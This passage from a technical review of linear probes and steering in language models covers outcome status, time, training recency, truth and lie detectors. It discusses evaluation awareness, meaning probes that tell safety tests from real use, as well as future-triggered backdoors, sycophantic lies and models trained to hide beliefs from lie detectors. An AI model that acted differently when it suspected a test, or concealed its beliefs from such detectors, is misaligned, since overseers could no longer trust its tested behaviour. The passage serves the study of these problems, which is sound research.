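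Projections on the probable–improbable direction correlated strongly with people's ratings of likelihood. Projections on the impossible–inconceivable direction correlated mainly with how easily people could picture what the sentence described, so this direction may represent imagery more than possibility.

#### Steering with possibility directions

In an appendix experiment, Lepori and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B while the models completed 30 sentence openings. They multiplied a direction by five and added it to the activation at every token. Without steering, Gemma completed "Someone fed the child with a" with endings such as "spoon" and "bottle of milk". The endings included "new song" and "video game" with the direction for impossible events, and "smile" with the direction for inconceivable events.

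Lepori and colleagues measured the effect by calculating how surprising the new endings were to the unsteered model. Surprise generally increased from improbable to impossible to inconceivable, as expected. However, steering can also make text more surprising by damaging the model's output. Some endings were fragments, such as "The", and Gemma's "impossible" tools for measuring furniture included a laser, which can measure furniture. The appendix compares the steered models only with unsteered ones. Adding random vectors of the same length would have shown how much of the surprise came from damage. The examples are preliminary evidence that the directions affect the text.

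#### Possibility and settlement

Losing 200 francs on shares is a probable event whether or not you sell them. Selling makes it impossible to recover the money on those shares, but this is because of the sale and not a law of nature, and recovery was possible the day before. There is little reason to expect a direction computed from sentences about cakes in freezers to respond to this change. Conversely, a loss to a dragon is impossible in reality but can be settled within a fairy tale.

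### When an event happens

Grammar often shows whether an event is past or future. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, trained probes for tense on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. At the best layer, the probes reached the maximum F1 score of 1.0 (F1 combines false alarms and misses into one number). But the score was already above 0.9 at the embedding layer. The probes used a scaled sum of all the token embeddings, so they could use words such as "will" and "drove".

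Klerings and colleagues also studied aspect, which is closer to outcome status than tense is. Aspect is the part of grammar that presents an action as completed ("She has driven her car") or ongoing ("She is driving her car"). The directions for tense and aspect were almost perpendicular (cosine 0.02). But aspect does not determine whether a loss is settled. "You have sold your losing shares" and "You have kept your losing shares" have the same tense and aspect, yet only the first describes a settled loss.

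A direction can have a strong effect on one task and a weak one on another, even within the same model. When Klerings and colleagues set the easy task of writing any sentence at all, steering with the tense directions produced the chosen tense without garbled output 94% of the time with Llama and 96% with Qwen. The figures for aspect were 66% and 51%. Steering was less effective when the prompt contained examples of a sentence being repeated or converted to another form. The best result for tense was then 73%, and the worst for aspect was 18%.

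Other studies measure how far away an event is. Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, gave seven models descriptions of situations with time horizons from one day to 500 years. They trained probes to separate short horizons from long ones, then projected the average activation for each of ten horizons onto the resulting directions. The projections roughly followed

projection = a + b × log(horizon in days),

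where a and b are constants for each layer. Under this formula, going from 1 day to 10 days changes the projection as much as going from 50 years to 500. The formula explained more than 90% of the variation on average in every model. But averaging removes most of the differences between individual prompts, so the fit does not show how well the projection would indicate the horizon of a single prompt.

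A measure of distance in time may not distinguish past from future. In *The Other Mind* (2025), the average activation of neurons that respond to years was lowest for years near the present and rose for years further into the past or future. For past years, the logarithm of the distance from 2025 explained 76% of the variation at the best layer of Qwen2.5-72B.

None of these measures is a substitute for a probe of outcome status. In the example of the binding contract to sell next week, the loss is settled even though the sale is in the future.

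### When the model learned about it

In 2024, Price and co-authors reported that probes could distinguish headlines from before and after a model's training cutoff with about 90% accuracy. They wanted to know whether someone could build a model with a hidden behaviour that only future events, meaning those after the cutoff, would trigger. But later headlines also mention people and events absent from the model's training data, so the probes may have detected unfamiliarity instead of time.

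Old but unfamiliar headlines would help to separate the two explanations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses this approach for a related problem. If a benchmark mixes easy questions about events before the cutoff with questions about events after it, a model will get most of the earlier ones right and most of the later ones wrong. A probe for correct answers could then succeed just by detecting mentions of 2025. The study therefore adds obscure questions about earlier events, which models often get wrong. It also compares each probe with a classifier that uses only prompt features, such as year, topic, length and keywords.

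#### A direction for recent training

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, removed dates from the problem. They replaced each name in a set of facts about 16,000 famous people with a random string, such as "sjdhf". They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another. They then asked the model questions such as "What does sjdhf mean?" and recorded its activations.

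The average activations of the six groups, projected onto a suitable plane, lay close to a straight line in the order the model had trained on them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish people in the first group from people in the last. The probes were about 90% accurate on people not used to train them, and about 80% accurate in a version with more natural names, such as "prickly cyan mouse". Accuracy fell to 50% when the model had trained on all six groups mixed together from the start, so the probes were not detecting some other difference between the groups.

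Further experiments help to show whether the direction represents time or familiarity:

- **Unseen people.** People the model had not yet trained on lay at the opposite end of the line from the most recent group. A direction computed only from seen and unseen people also put the six groups in the right order.
- **More training.** Training on one group for 15 passes through the data instead of 5 moved it further towards the "recent" end.
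- **Repeated training.** When the model trained on an earlier group again, that group moved to the "recent" end.
- **Mixed training.** After 30 more passes with all the groups mixed together, probes could still distinguish the first and last groups 63% of the time, although the model had now seen both equally recently.

The results for unseen people and for more training support familiarity over a pure record of time, which should not depend on the number of training passes. The repeated-training result fits both explanations. The mixed-training result is hard to explain with either, because by the end the groups were equal in recency and in total training.

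Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether familiarity simply means that the model is more confident about some people than others. They selected people from early and late training so that the two sets matched on seven measures of the model's output, such as its uncertainty about the next token. This made little difference at most token positions. Matching on six measures of the activations, such as their length, also had little effect. The direction seems to reflect something these measures don't capture about how recently and how thoroughly the model trained on a person.

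The model could also learn to report this information. After further fine-tuning, it was 79.8% accurate at identifying which of two training stages a new string came from. There is no evidence that models use the information without such fine-tuning.

#### Facts that may have changed

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a fact, such as the name of a team's coach, had changed since the model's cutoff. On questions about all years from 2010 to 2026, AUROC was 0.94–0.98 in six models. The year in the question was a strong clue, because most questions about changed facts concerned recent years. With only questions about years after the cutoff, AUROC fell to 0.80–0.93.

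The remaining signal is not just a lack of confidence, since the probe's scores correlated only weakly with those of a probe for correct answers (at most 0.12 in absolute value) and a probe for uncertainty (at most 0.20). Elbadry and colleagues also found that the probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, but this is weaker evidence because perpendicular probes can still give correlated scores.

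A model can't have learned about a change that happened after its training data ended, so the probe must rely on signs that a change is likely, such as the kind of job or how long someone has held it. It does better than a simple estimate based on how often such facts change. Using the probe to choose which 20% of the facts to check would find 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 49% for the simple estimate. Such a probe could help decide what to look up, but it predicts changes in the world, whereas an outcome-status probe detects what the prompt describes.

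### Test or real use

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves the same way in real use. Researchers have therefore looked for directions that distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. They call a model's ability to tell the two apart evaluation awareness.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, computed difference-of-means probes from six datasets at each of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B. The probe they chose for further work had an AUROC of 0.816 on a set of test and real-use prompts. Random directions scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. The chosen layer was the best on these same prompts, so 0.816 is probably slightly too high.

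Nguyen and colleagues then applied the probe to four datasets for studying deception. It classified 100%, 94%, 81% and 37% of their prompts as tests. The researchers suggest that many safety tests already look artificial to models. But they also noticed that test-like prompts tended to be more structured, and that the probe could classify ordinary users' maths questions as tests.

#### The format confound

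Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested whether such probes detect a prompt's layout. Tests often have a fixed format, such as a question with four lettered answers, whereas users write more freely. Devbunova trained a standard probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate benchmark questions from users' messages of similar length. Another probe, trained on a balanced set, also saw conversational prompts from a benchmark and users' messages that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions. The table shows how often each probe classified prompts as tests:

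| Prompts | Source | Format | Standard probe | Balanced probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | test | structured | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of benchmark dialogues | test | free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' messages | real use | free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions | real use | structured | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's output tracked the format of the text almost perfectly, whatever the source. Rewriting users' messages in a formal academic tone without changing their format had almost no effect, so format mattered much more than style.

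The balanced probe could have learned to recognise the sources of its prompts, because all the free-form test prompts came from one dataset and all the structured real-use prompts from one rewriting process. The table therefore doesn't establish Devbunova's conclusion that the probe learned the real difference between tests and ordinary use. The opening line of an ordinary conversation contains little to suggest a test, so the score of 100% looks more like recognition of a dataset than awareness of being tested. A fairer check would use a new source for each of the four kinds of prompt.

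#### A direction from 16 pairs

The direction in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* is less prone to this problem, because the 16 prompt pairs have the same format and differ only in wording. For example, the model is talking to "a real user" in one prompt and "an AI evaluator" in the other. But the held-out prompts came from an honesty benchmark and from real conversations, which differ in topic, style and length. The AUROC of at least 0.7 at the best layer could partly reflect format if the direction responds to it. The random-direction baseline can't rule this out, because random directions are no more likely to track format than to track testing. Running the probe on Devbunova's four kinds of prompt would test this more directly.

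One of the six models, Nemotron, gave inconsistent results. With activations averaged over all tokens, the direction in its middle layers had an AUROC of about 0.3 on the honesty benchmark, so it tended to put test prompts on the wrong side. A threshold set on two other benchmarks also gave accuracy below chance. A direction that represented being tested should put test prompts from all benchmarks on the same side.

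The study also compared the projections with what the models wrote. Another language model, GPT-5.4, rated each response from 0 to 3 for signs that the model thought it was being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's responses received a 0. The correlation between these ratings and the projections stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction gave a correlation at least as high.

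Steering had a clearer effect. Adding the direction for "an AI evaluator" raised the average rating by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. But this direction was computed from the words "real user" and "AI evaluator", so it might simply make a model write more about evaluators.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether steering could change a model's test performance. They instructed Llama to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous knowledge, which reduced its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probes recovered less than 5% of this difference, or about 2 percentage points. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the model was in real use recovered 83%, or about 36 points. Llama could evidently respond to information about its situation, but steering with these directions was a poor way to provide it.

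Whether a prompt is a test depends on who sent it and why, not on the events it describes. Both prompts in each of Walsh and Barkett's pairs are part of the same experiment, so a difference between tests and real use can't explain why their direction separates the two prompts.

### The model's own coming answer

A model's answer is also an outcome that can be open or decided. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) studied how this changes while Llama-3.2-3B reasons through a multiple-choice question. At each token of a response, they tried alternative tokens and let the model finish its reasoning many times. The share of runs that ended in each answer gave the outcome distribution for that token. If 60% of the runs end in B and 40% in D, for example, the answer is still open.

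This procedure is expensive, so Zur and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the distribution from a single activation. They measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = ∑ₖ oₖ log(oₖ / qₖ),

where oₖ is the true share of answer k and qₖ is the predicted share. The result is zero for a perfect prediction. If the true shares are 60% and 40%, predicting 80% and 20% gives an error of about 0.10.

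On ten algebra questions, the average error at layer 8 was 0.11, compared with 1.53 for always predicting equal shares and 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. Because the reasoning text itself might reveal Llama's later answers, Zur and colleagues also gave the text to Gemma-2-2B and trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict those answers. These probes had an error of 0.19. Most of the information was therefore available from the text, but Llama's activations seemed to contain some additional information about its own next steps.

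This conclusion needs a larger test. The held-out tokens came from the same responses as the training tokens, and neighbouring tokens usually have similar distributions, so the probes could do well without learning anything that applies to new questions. This overlap affects both models' probes, but not necessarily equally. Holding out whole questions would remove it. Llama's activations also have more values than Gemma's, which may have made its probes more accurate.

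Zur and colleagues also tried to steer Llama towards particular answers. In one question, a book sells at a profit at one price and the model has to work out the profit or loss at another. Steering towards "3% profit" worked fairly well until the model wrote "loss", but almost never worked afterwards. Across four questions, steering tended to work better when the model was already more likely to reach the answer, with an average correlation of 0.64 between steering success and the answer's existing probability, both on logarithmic scales.

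The outcome described in a prompt can be settled while the model's answer is still undecided, or the reverse. For example, "You sold the shares and lost 200 francs. How much do you bet?" describes a settled loss, but the model's bet may still be undecided. In a version where you still hold the shares, the loss is open, but the model might give the same bet every time.

Outcome status and betting behaviour can still be hard to separate in activations. If a model bets less after settled losses, a probe for small bets will also separate settled prompts from open ones. Walsh and Barkett largely avoided this problem by computing their training direction from prompts that don't ask for a bet. A direction computed from their behaviour prompts could reflect bet size as well as outcome status, so a comparison of the two directions should also control for bet size, for example by using only settled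 and open prompts that led to the same bet.

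## Whether a direction reads the named property or a correlate

A held-out test compares a probe's output with labels, so a probe can pass by detecting anything that accompanies the labels in both the training and the test prompts. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short proof that even a perfect score can't rule this out. Let T be 1 if a prompt has the named property and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be a correlated property that is also 1 or 0. Compare these two scores:

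s₁ = T

s₂ = T + 0.5N

Prompts with the named property get 1 or 1.5 on s₂, and the others get 0 or 0.5. Both scores therefore rank every positive prompt above every negative one, which gives an AUROC of 1. But only s₂ changes when N changes and T stays the same.

Control tasks don't reveal when a probe reads a mixture of the named property and its correlates, because they test only for memorisation. Devbunova's probe for test prompts is an extreme case, because it tracked the prompts' format. Researchers have looked hardest for correlates in probes for truth and have found several.

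### Negated statements

Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes were small neural networks that performed well on topics they had not been trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt them for LLaMA 30b. The new probes classified 81–83% of held-out scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer. When Levinstein and Herrmann negated the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%. For statements about companies, accuracy fell from 72–77% to 43–56%.

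Accuracy below 50% means that the probes often classified a negated statement the same way as the original. A probe unaffected by the word "not" would have scored about 18% on the negated facts, so the negation had some effect. Training on both the original facts and negated statements about companies helped only a little, raising accuracy on the negated facts to 53–60%.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that the problem goes beyond negation. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is uncontroversial, so a probe that detects whether a statement is true and commonly believed, or true and easy to check online, would match the labels as well as one that detects truth alone. Adding negations to the training data rules out one alternative, but ruling out "true and commonly believed" would require true statements that few people believe, and researchers would struggle to agree on their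 labels.

Methods that don't use labels have a similar weakness. Contrast-Consistent Search trains a probe to give opposite outputs for a statement and its negation, and a probe that only detects "not" meets this requirement. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests at the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, although about half the statements in each group were true. Accuracy was between 50% and 57%.

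### Two truth directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure on negations with two directions. They approximate the activation of a statement as

a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, works differently for the two kinds. Among affirmative statements, the true ones lie further along it than the false ones, but among negated statements the order is reversed.

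The average difference between true and false statements is 2(t_G + t_P) if they are affirmative and 2(t_G − t_P) if they are negated. A difference of means computed from affirmative statements alone therefore points along t_G + t_P. Before scaling, the gap between true and false negated statements along this direction is

2(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

The probe ranks negated statements correctly if t_G is longer than t_P, does no better than chance if they are equally long, and reverses the ranking if t_P is longer.

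This can explain the reversal that Poulis and colleagues found on negated facts in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, where the AUROC was near 0. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and t_G about 0.1. Each explained about 0.33 at layer 12, and t_G dominated from around layer 16. The probes recovered in the middle layers, as the formula predicts, although it applies only approximately to these probes because they used logistic regression. Bürger and colleagues had found that at layer 12 of a closely related model, a probe trained on affirmative statements failed to separate true negated statements from false ones.

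The probes in the early layers may have been detecting whether a city and country match, rather than whether the statement is true. The product τp is 1 for "Paris is in France", which is true and affirmative, and for "Paris is not in France", which is false and negated. It is −1 for both "Paris is in Australia" and "Paris is not in Australia". So t_P separates matching city–country pairs from mismatched ones, and a model could represent this before it has taken "not" into account. An affirmative statement of this kind is true exactly when its pair matches, so no held-out set of affirmative statements could have revealed the difference.

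Training on both affirmative and negated statements largely solves this problem. Bürger and colleagues' general direction worked on both kinds of statement about new topics, and on statements joined by "and" or "or". *Social Priors* (2026) fitted the same kind of direction to Qwen3-32B, where it had an AUROC of 1.0 within each polarity. In 15 fine-tuned versions of the model, it scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on held-out statements. However, in the median model, a threshold that misclassified 1% of false statements as true correctly identified only half of the true ones.

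### Harder statements and instructions

A direction that works on negated statements can still fail when the model has to work out whether a statement is true. Poulis and colleagues tested this with statements about how many cities in a list are in a given country. The model can check whether both cities are in the country when the list has two, but it has to count when the list has three or more. Probes trained and tested on lists of five cities had an AUROC of 0.82, so the activations contained some information about the answer, but probes trained on lists of two scored only 0.57 on lists of five. Similarly, probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

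A probe trained on simple facts may therefore detect whether a combination, such as Paris and France, is familiar to the model. The evidence for this is incomplete because the harder statements were also longer, and a probe can fail on new prompts for many reasons.

Instructions in the prompt changed which tasks the probes transferred to. When Poulis and colleagues gave Llama bare statements, probes trained on two-operation equations transferred poorly to simple facts, negated facts and facts joined by "and". When they asked the model to judge each statement, the average AUROC on these three tasks rose to 0.96. Starting the prompt with random words or "Read the following sentence" had no such effect.

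The instructed prompts ended with "Answer:", so the model's next word would be its verdict. The probes may have detected this upcoming answer instead of a judgement that the model makes whenever it reads a statement. One of the control experiments supports this interpretation. When the prompts kept the opening question but dropped the final "Answer:", the directions were closely aligned with those from bare statements.

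### Kinds of truth and kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tested whether truth directions carry over between five types of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one type worked well on the others.

Ying and colleagues also collected two unusual kinds of lie. To produce sycophantic lies, they asked the model science questions, then repeated each question with a biography of a supposed expert who preferred a different answer from the model's. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted this as a lie. For expectation-inverted lies, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers counted the true ones as lies.

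Probes trained on the five types of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these lies. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five types. The unusual labels help explain this low score. A probe that had learned only literal truth would have learned it backwards and scored close to 0. A probe that had learned only whether a statement was what the user wanted should have scored well above 0.5, because most of the ordinary statements answered a request for a fact. The actual probe probably detected a mixture of the two.

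#### Why joint training works

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction can exist even when narrow probes fail to find it. They are replying to studies such as *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), which found that probes for correct answers didn't transfer between tasks and concluded that each task has its own geometry.

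An invented example shows how joint training can help. Suppose truth shifts activations by (1, 0, 1) for ordinary facts and by (0, 1, 1) for sycophantic answers. The direction (1, 0, 0) separates true from false facts perfectly but is useless for sycophantic answers. Training on both datasets rules out this direction and moves the probe towards the third coordinate, which both shifts share. However, joint training would also succeed if the shifts had nothing in common. If they were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the direction (1, 1, 0) would separate true from false in both datasets. A joint probe can therefore succeed even if the model has no general representation of truth.

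The sycophancy data also have a confound. The expert preferred the model's original answer in the honest examples but always preferred a different one in the lies. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the expert's disagreement with the original answer, whatever the model then said. Cases where the expert disagreed and the model kept its answer would show whether the probe detects lying or disagreement.

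Ying and colleagues offer more direct evidence that directions range from general to specific. They found a direction that separated true from false statements on all the datasets, removed it from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. This gave five perpendicular directions that all worked broadly. After removing these and the directions shared by smaller groups of datasets, they still found directions that were accurate on one dataset and near chance on the others. The phrase "the truth direction" is therefore misleading for Llama, because many directions separate true from false statements, each over its own range of cases.

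#### Predicting transfer

The covariance-weighted cosine predicted transfer between these probes almost perfectly, far better than the ordinary cosine did. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the weighted cosine explained at least 95% of the variation in transfer, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 1%.

The close fit is partly expected, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test prompts, and one of those probes was trained on that kind of prompt. That probe was nearly perfect, so its scores closely tracked the labels, and any other probe whose scores correlated with them was bound to do well. The measure is still useful for detecting correlates. If the scores of an outcome-status probe correlated strongly with those of a probe for the word "closed", the two would be hard to tell apart on those prompts, even if their directions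 looked very different.

#### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions. They measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. On average, directions specific to one dataset raised this ratio by about 5% (a change of 0.05 in its logarithm), and the general direction lowered it by about 7% (a change of −0.07).

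These effects are small, and the comparison favoured the specific directions, most of which came from factual datasets. The general direction also came partly from sycophancy data, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even worse. The result is consistent with the general direction being only a combination of specific ones. It also means the direction that detects a property most widely may be a poor choice for steering.

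### Truth, instructions and likelihood

Expectation-inverted lies separate truth from what the user asked for. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, made similar tests for three possible correlates of truth:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt rewarded wrong answers, which made a wrong answer more probable than the correct one.
- **Persona belief.** The model played a character who privately believed something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
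- **Compliance.** The prompt asked for an answer in square brackets. The correct answer ignored this request, as in "(13)" for 7 + 6, and the wrong answer followed it, as in "[11]".

In each test, a probe that tracked the correlate would rank false answers above true ones. The researchers also had models answer questions as characters such as a flat-earther. In one version, the true answers came after an ordinary system prompt and the false ones came after the character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character. In the other version, both answers came after the character's prompt. The table gives AUROCs for five of the probes, all linear, on Llama 3.3 70B. The probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" comes from Cooney (2026), *Did you lie?*.

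| Training data | Characters, different prompts | Characters, same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and negated facts | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
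| Facts, negated facts and forced wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All five probes do well in the first column, but two of them fall below chance when the system prompt no longer reveals the answer. Removing one correlate from the training data leaves the others in place. Training on both facts and negated facts corrects for negation, but the probe trained this way still ranks wrong answers that follow the instruction above correct ones that don't.

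The probe in the last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own. In a third of its training data, the model was told to answer a question incorrectly, so the true answer was improbable and went against the instruction. The probe's perfect scores on likelihood and compliance mostly confirm that this training worked. Its score of 0.98 on the characters is more impressive, because the training data contained no characters. Other correlates probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored only 0.17 on the characters with the same prompt.

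Cooney found that, across 31 models, detectors got better at catching lies that a prompt had asked for as the models became more capable. But every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said.

### Labels that cancel a confound

Changing the labels can remove some correlates without having to find them first. In the scheme of Bhandari and colleagues, the probe predicts whether the word "True" or "False", added after a model's answer to a trivia question, is right:

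| Answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| correct | True | right |
| correct | False | wrong |
| incorrect | True | wrong |
| incorrect | False | right |

Suppose 80 of 100 short answers are correct, and half of the correct answers and half of the incorrect ones get the word "True" while the rest get "False". The added word is then accurate for 40 correct answers and 10 incorrect ones, or 50 of the 100, so knowing that an answer is short no longer helps predict whether the word is accurate. The same is true of every other feature of the question or answer, including ones nobody has thought of.

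A probe can still use length if it combines it with the added word. Among short answers followed by "True", the word is right in 40 of 50 cases. A neural network can learn this combination, as Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge, but a linear probe is less able to. If length and the added word each shifted the activations by a fixed amount, the average activation would be the same for both labels, and the difference of means would be zero. A linear probe trained on these labels therefore needs activations in which the model has already combined the answer with the added word. The model could have used length to judge the answer, but the probe can't do so on its own.

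Bhandari and colleagues trained their probes on questions from TriviaQA and tested them on questions from HaluEval and PopQA. They compared the scheme with ordinary labels for correct and incorrect answers, using the same kind of neural network for both. The last column gives the result for the best of three linear probes. Choosing that probe by its test score slightly inflates the result.

| Test set | Model | Scheme, neural network | Ordinary labels, neural network | Scheme, best linear probe |
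|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Gemma-2-2B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| HaluEval | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| HaluEval | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| PopQA | Gemma-2-2B | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| PopQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

The scheme transferred better than ordinary labels in five of the six cases. On new questions from TriviaQA itself, ordinary labels did better for Gemma (0.77 against 0.76) and Llama (0.75 against 0.69). Ordinary labels would produce this pattern if they let a probe learn shortcuts that work on only one dataset. But the scheme's probes used the added word, while the others used the end of the answer, so some of the scheme's advantage may come from the token position.

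On TriviaQA, the neural networks beat the best linear probe by 0.05 to 0.10. They may have found information about correctness that no single direction captures, or they may have combined shortcuts with the added word. The scores don't show which explanation is right, so the linear scores are the safer evidence of what a model represents.

### A two-by-two test for outcome status

Walsh and Barkett acknowledge that their direction may track a broad contrast between open and closed framings. Their prompt labels, "realized_closed" and "paper_open", combine outcome status with that contrast, and descriptions of settled outcomes are likely to contain words such as "closed" and "final". The DeepSeek prompts don't rule out this explanation, because a new author would probably use similar words for the same labels.

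Another result leaves open the possibility that the direction detects something simpler than settlement. When Walsh and Barkett asked Gemma, without steering, to label the behaviour prompts as "REALIZED" or "PAPER", it was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weak evidence, because some prompts contained the instruction twice and Gemma chose "PAPER" for 86% of all the prompts.

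Researchers could test this by varying an outcome's status and the wording separately, as in the proposed design below. The table uses "unsettled" for open outcomes to distinguish them from the word "open".

| Status | With "closed" | With "open" |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | The café next door is closed. You sold the shares, which were down 200 francs. | The café next door is open. You sold the shares, which were down 200 francs. |
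| Unsettled | The café next door is closed. You kept the shares, which were down 200 francs. | The café next door is open. You kept the shares, which were down 200 francs. |

The café has nothing to do with the shares, so the word can change without changing the status of the loss. Wording closer to the outcome would be riskier because closing a brokerage account, for example, might itself settle the loss.

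In a simple model, the average projection in each cell is

m + aS + bW,

where m is the overall average, S is 1 for settled outcomes and −1 for unsettled ones, and W is 1 for "closed" and −1 for "open". The predictions below use m = 0 and invented values of a and b:

| What the direction detects | Settled, "closed" | Settled, "open" | Unsettled, "closed" | Unsettled, "open" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
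| Only status (a = 2, b = 0) | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Mostly status (a = 1.5, b = 0.5) | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Mostly wording (a = 0.5, b = 1.5) | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Only wording (a = 0, b = 2) | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |

All four hypotheses predict the same gap, 4, between settled prompts with "closed" and unsettled prompts with "open", so the original pairs could not distinguish the hypotheses if wording always accompanied status. The middle two columns can be used to distinguish them. Settled prompts with "open" have a higher projection than unsettled prompts with "closed" if the direction mostly detects status, and a lower one if it mostly detects wording.

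Klein uses the same comparison, but it isn't enough, because a direction that detects mostly status passes it even if wording also influences the projection. The researcher should also measure how far the projection moves when only the word changes. In Klein's experiments, such influence could be large even in accurate probes. Klein trained some probes for opinions of a restaurant's service on reviews in which opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. In the Qwen2.5-7B probes whose AUROC was equivalent to the best, changing only the opinion of the food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service.

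Klein also made edits that should change neither property, such as replacing a neutral word with a synonym. For the café prompts, "next door" could become "nearby". If this moved the projection as much as changing "closed" to "open", the effect of the "closed" to "open" edit would be little evidence of which property the direction reads.

A direction could pass the café test and still detect completion in general. A second set of prompts could replace the café with something else that is finished or unfinished, as in "The repairs to your kitchen are finished." If the status of the repairs changed the projection and the status of the café did not, the direction would respond to completion more than to the word "closed". If neither changed it, the evidence that the direction reads settlement would be much stronger, although it might still detect the words "sold" and "kept". The prompts should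 therefore describe a sale in many different ways.

If wording did turn out to matter, the same design could correct for it. In Klein's experiments, probes for the sentiment of product reviews came to depend on words such as "I" and "my" when the training data linked those words to sentiment, even though they are unrelated to it in ordinary reviews. Balancing the training data mostly removed this dependence. Similarly, computing a difference of means from equal numbers of prompts in all four cells would cancel the average effect of the word.

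The test would not need many prompts. On Walsh and Barkett's validation pairs, the gap was 413 and the differences within pairs had a standard deviation of about 310. If the effect of the word varied as much between scenarios, n scenarios would have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about

2.8 × 310 / √n

at the usual 5% significance level. This is 164, or 40% of the original gap, for 28 scenarios, and 41, or 10%, for about 450. Changing one word in an unrelated sentence probably has a less variable effect than changing the outcome, so fewer scenarios might be enough.

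## What linear decodability shows about representation

Suppose a probe for outcome status passed every test so far, including the one with the café. A researcher might then conclude that Gemma represents outcome status, by reasoning like this:

1. The probe predicts outcome status on new prompts.
2. So the activations contain information about outcome status.
3. The information is in a form that later layers could read.
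4. So the model represents outcome status.

Held-out tests can establish step 1. Step 2 is true but trivial, because the prompt already contains the information. Step 3 also holds for some untrained networks. Step 4 doesn't follow, because it also depends on what the model does with the information.

### The text already contains the information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information,

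I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Here T is the label and R is the activation. H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains given the activation. If settled and open prompts are equally common, H(T) is 1 bit.

Alain and Bengio observed that a network can't add information to what its input contains. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Pimentel and colleagues assume that no two texts produce exactly the same activation. This is plausible if, like them, we ignore rounding, because two texts are extremely unlikely to match in thousands of continuous values. Under this assumption, someone with unlimited computing power could work out the text from its activation, so the network doesn't lose information either.

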